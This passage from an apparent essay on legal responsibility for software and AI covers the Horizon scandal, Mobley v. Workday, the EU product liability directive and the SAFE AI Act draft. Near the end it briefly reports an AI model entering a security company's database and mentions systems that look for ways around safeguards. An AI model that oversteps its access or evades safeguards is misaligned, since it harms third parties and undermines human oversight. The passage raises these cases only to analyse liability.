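Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a postmistress in Scotland was recording the arrival of £8,000 at a branch when the screen froze. She pressed a key several times, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times, making the branch appear £24,000 short. The duplicate entries are visible in the transaction log but not in the balance, which shows only the shortfall.

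Even a system that is nearly always right can produce poor evidence, because prosecutors pick out the accounts that show a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 52 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters at another 50 branches steal money that year, about half of the shortfalls will be false, even though 99.99% of the accounts are free of software errors.

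In December 2019, in a civil case brought by subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls. Appeal courts had quashed more than 70 convictions by June 2022, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

The part the presumption played is less clear than many accounts suggest. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, as far as he knows, nobody quoted it in proceedings involving a subpostmaster. Critics reply that it shifted the burden of proof anyway, and they have a point, since a prosecutor can benefit from a presumption without mentioning it, by offering no evidence that the computer worked. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that defendants had been "inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden" (quoted in infolaw's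 *The Post Office Horizon scandal*). But the court blamed the Post Office for creating the burden, by insisting that Horizon was reliable and withholding documents that suggested otherwise. infolaw considers the failure to disclose documents only part of the explanation.

Section 69 might not have saved many of the defendants. When the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra in 2010, an engineer from Fujitsu, the company responsible for Horizon, gave evidence defending the system. Since a store detective's evidence was enough to show that a till was working properly, the engineer's evidence would presumably have been enough for Horizon.

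Bohm and colleagues propose a two-stage process that is more useful than a certificate. If someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds, the party relying on it would first disclose its records of known bugs, its audits and its procedures for changing the software. A detailed examination would follow if those records revealed problems or were missing. Well-run organisations already keep such records, so the first stage should be cheap. It would also have given the subpostmasters the documents they lacked. For an AI system, the records would need to identify the version in use and include its test results, because a list of known bugs is less informative when nobody can trace a wrong answer to a line of code.

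### What the government has done since

*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a government call for evidence issued in January 2025, asked for views on the presumption. In its reply, Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, argued that section 69 and the presumption were both out of date. It proposed levels of scrutiny that would separate AI systems from devices that follow fixed rules.

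No legislation had followed a year later, so members of the House of Lords tried to add some to the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed requiring prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. A previous government had objected to a similar idea in 2024, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent and a change could delay them. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron treated this reliance as a reason for change, asking how evidence so common could be allowed to remain above the law.

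On 10 March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a milder amendment. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that satisfied the court. In the debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Lord Arbuthnot said the minister seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also cited a letter from her describing stricter practice abroad. In Germany, for instance, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. Baroness Kidron called the plan for new rules a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could prove it without access to the system. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the Bill became law without it.

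In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) also records a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The drafts aimed to promote compliance with the existing law on hearsay. Under one provision of that law, when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. It also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

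*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Eighteen months after the call for evidence, the presumption was still in place. New procedural rules could make it easier to challenge computer evidence, but they probably couldn't abolish the presumption, because it comes from the common law.

The United States has considered a rule that separates simple instruments from other machines. Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers AI-generated evidence without an expert witness, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Judges would test the output much as they test an expert's opinion, by asking whether it came from reliable methods reliably applied. The version published for comment exempted simple scientific instruments. In practice, this is close to the third-category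 view, since courts would not trust complex systems as they trust a thermometer, but would not treat them as witnesses either. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules deferred the proposal in May 2026, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), though Utah had adopted its own rule on machine-generated evidence in March.

### A software vendor as a legal agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he had applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley, who is African American, over 40, and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it.

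In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's main claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to proceed. The federal anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Other courts had held that a firm becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. If so, the legal agent is Workday, the company. Lin did not need to decide whether its software was an agent in the sense of pursuing goals.

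She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program "is not participating in the determination of which employees to hire". Neither is the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections. The complaint alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

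Lin's test was which function the employer had delegated, not how the software performed it, so her ruling does not settle whether AI is a tool. She discussed a 1982 case about a company that calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables, which led to higher payments for men. She wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system to do the same calculation. Such a system could be a spreadsheet with readable formulas. By the same test, a vendor whose opaque language model only corrected the spelling in rejection letters would probably not be an agent. Lin mentioned machine learning when she described Workday's product, but she did not ask whether the product had goals or whether anyone could explain its decisions.

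Her reasoning also addressed a gap in liability. At the hearing, she had described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them what it does. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This gap is narrower than the responsibility gap Matthias described, because the vendor in the example meant to do wrong. It would come from how a statute defined its terms, and a court could close it by reading "agent" to include the vendor.

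Mobley lost two other arguments. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it found candidates for employers. Lin also held that he had not alleged any intention to discriminate. His claim of *disparate impact* survived. Such claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever anyone intended. They suit opaque software because people can look for a disparity by comparing results, without reading the model's weights. If a tool advances 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants with similar qualifications, the ratio is 0.7, below the four-fifths that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough warning sign.

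Lin made these rulings on the pleadings and did not find that Workday's tools discriminate. On a motion to dismiss, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the court decides whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. That would be a better answer to a claim of intentional discrimination than to one of disparate impact, since a model can rely on details that correlate with age or illness, such as a gap in employment.

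Three later rulings kept the case alive without settling it:

- In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claims, so that other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had stated that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.
- On 6 March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. She dismissed some claims under California law, and one from a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, but let the plaintiffs amend them.
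- In June 2026 she allowed the amended California claims to proceed. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customer was. Under California law, an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring, because her earlier order had not permitted the plaintiffs to add them.

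### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union applies product liability law to physical injuries caused by AI. A directive adopted in 2024 to replace rules from 1985 expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

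Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A provider that replaces a model without notice therefore can't escape liability by showing that the version it first sold was safe. If a hospital substantially modifies a product, perhaps by retraining it, and the manufacturer doesn't control the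 change, the hospital can become liable as a manufacturer.

One defence still depends on foresight. Manufacturers can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It might once have covered the side effects of training a model on insecure code, but it probably no longer does, because researchers have now reported them.

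Opacity mostly affects the proof. Suppose the mole detector described earlier misses a patient's melanoma, and she sues its maker:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of updates.
2. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the detector was defective.
3. If the maker complies but the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.
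4. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help, but they don't determine when a statistical tool is defective. If the maker accurately advertised that the detector finds 95 cancers in 100, an informed buyer would expect it to miss some, so one missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. The existence of a better detector doesn't prove one either, because the directive expressly rules out that inference.

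Causation can be just as hard to prove. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of missed cancers from 5 in 100 to 8, and the old version would have caught the additional three. A patient whose cancer the new version missed has only a 3 in 8 chance (37.5%) of being one of those three, so she can't show from statistics alone that the update probably caused her harm. But if the maker has kept the old version, an expert can run it on her photograph to see whether it would have caught her cancer. In that case, disclosure helps her more than a general presumption.

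The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI systems cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exclusions for property and data used only for work. Financial loss alone does not count, and neither does discrimination. Matthias's lift company would have to compensate a passenger whom its learning lift injured, whether or not the company deserved blame, but it would owe nothing under the directive for the executive's missed meeting. The directive would not help Mobley or the traveller whom an airline's chatbot misled about visas.

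In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Bryson had earlier warned against firms using machines in this way to avoid responsibility for harm.

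### Risky agents without intentions

Many other rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, and they fit AI less easily than product liability does. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues over a false statement generally has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on the AI's own intentions, a firm could avoid it by using AI in place of employees.

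"The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" proposes judging AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, rather than by intent. In practice, the people who design, deploy and use a system would have to meet those standards. The paper argues that replacing a human agent with an AI system should not reduce anyone's duty of care. For defamation, it prefers to compare an AI system to a badly designed product rather than to a reckless journalist. The law forgives some honest mistakes by journalists so that people will not be afraid to discuss public affairs, but a program can't be frightened into silence. For copyright, the test would be whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, without examining every output separately.

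In the proposal, "agent" means something that acts on behalf of people, whether or not it pursues goals of its own. A defender of the tool view could therefore accept almost all of the proposal. So could a defender of the agent view, because evidence that a system looks for ways around safeguards helps establish what reasonable care requires.

An objective standard doesn't guarantee that victims will win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. It found no evidence that the company had known of the falsehood or been reckless, and no proof that it had been negligent. It also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the main dispute would be whether such warnings are enough. Strict liability would be simpler for errors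 that a firm knows its product will keep making, though it could discourage firms from offering useful but imperfect systems.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

A discussion draft in the US Congress, called the SAFE AI Act, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so its final form and prospects are uncertain.

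The Claude incidents show what the liability rule might add. The EU directive would not compensate the security company whose database Claude Mythos 5 entered, because only individuals can claim. Under ordinary negligence law, the company would have to show that Anthropic had been careless. Depending on its final wording, a rule covering unintended actions might let the company recover by showing only what the model did. Employers can similarly be liable when an employee harms a stranger in the course of work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves.

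That resemblance does not show that the draft adopts the agent view, since strict liability for blasting works in much the same way even though explosives have no goals. Placing evaluators inside companies does not show it either, since US nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. The clearest departure from the treatment of ordinary products is the power to limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit restricts what a system is able to do before anyone has decided how to use it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would control what it is allowed to do.

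### Which rules keep the tool view?

| Rule | What decides the outcome | Relation to the tool view |
|---|---|---|
| English presumption | Whether anyone has produced evidence of a fault | Keeps it, and gives complex software the trust suited to simple devices |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Which function the employer delegated | Keeps responsibility with firms, but separates a screening vendor from a spreadsheet maker |
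| EU directive | Whether the product was as safe as people may expect | Keeps it, with changes for learning and opacity |
| Ayres and Balkin's proposal | Whether the people behind the system met an objective standard | Keeps responsibility with people, despite the word "agent" |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Whether the model's unintended action harmed a third party | Keeps developers responsible, but departs from ordinary product oversight by allowing limits on capabilities |

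None of these rules makes an AI system responsible, and the US patent guidance likewise treats AI as an instrument because only people can be inventors. The law therefore mostly follows the tool view when assigning responsibility. But the rules differ on what a court should presume when an instrument is too complicated to check. An English court presumes that the computer worked until the defendant produces evidence that it didn't. A court applying the EU directive can presume that the product was defective once the injured person has shown that this is likely and that full proof would be too hard.

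The two rules differ partly because one covers evidence in criminal trials and the other covers compensation. The difference is still hard to justify, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongly paid claim. A defendant facing prison has at least as much reason as an injured consumer to ask for the records of whoever runs the system, and usually no better chance of explaining the fault without them.
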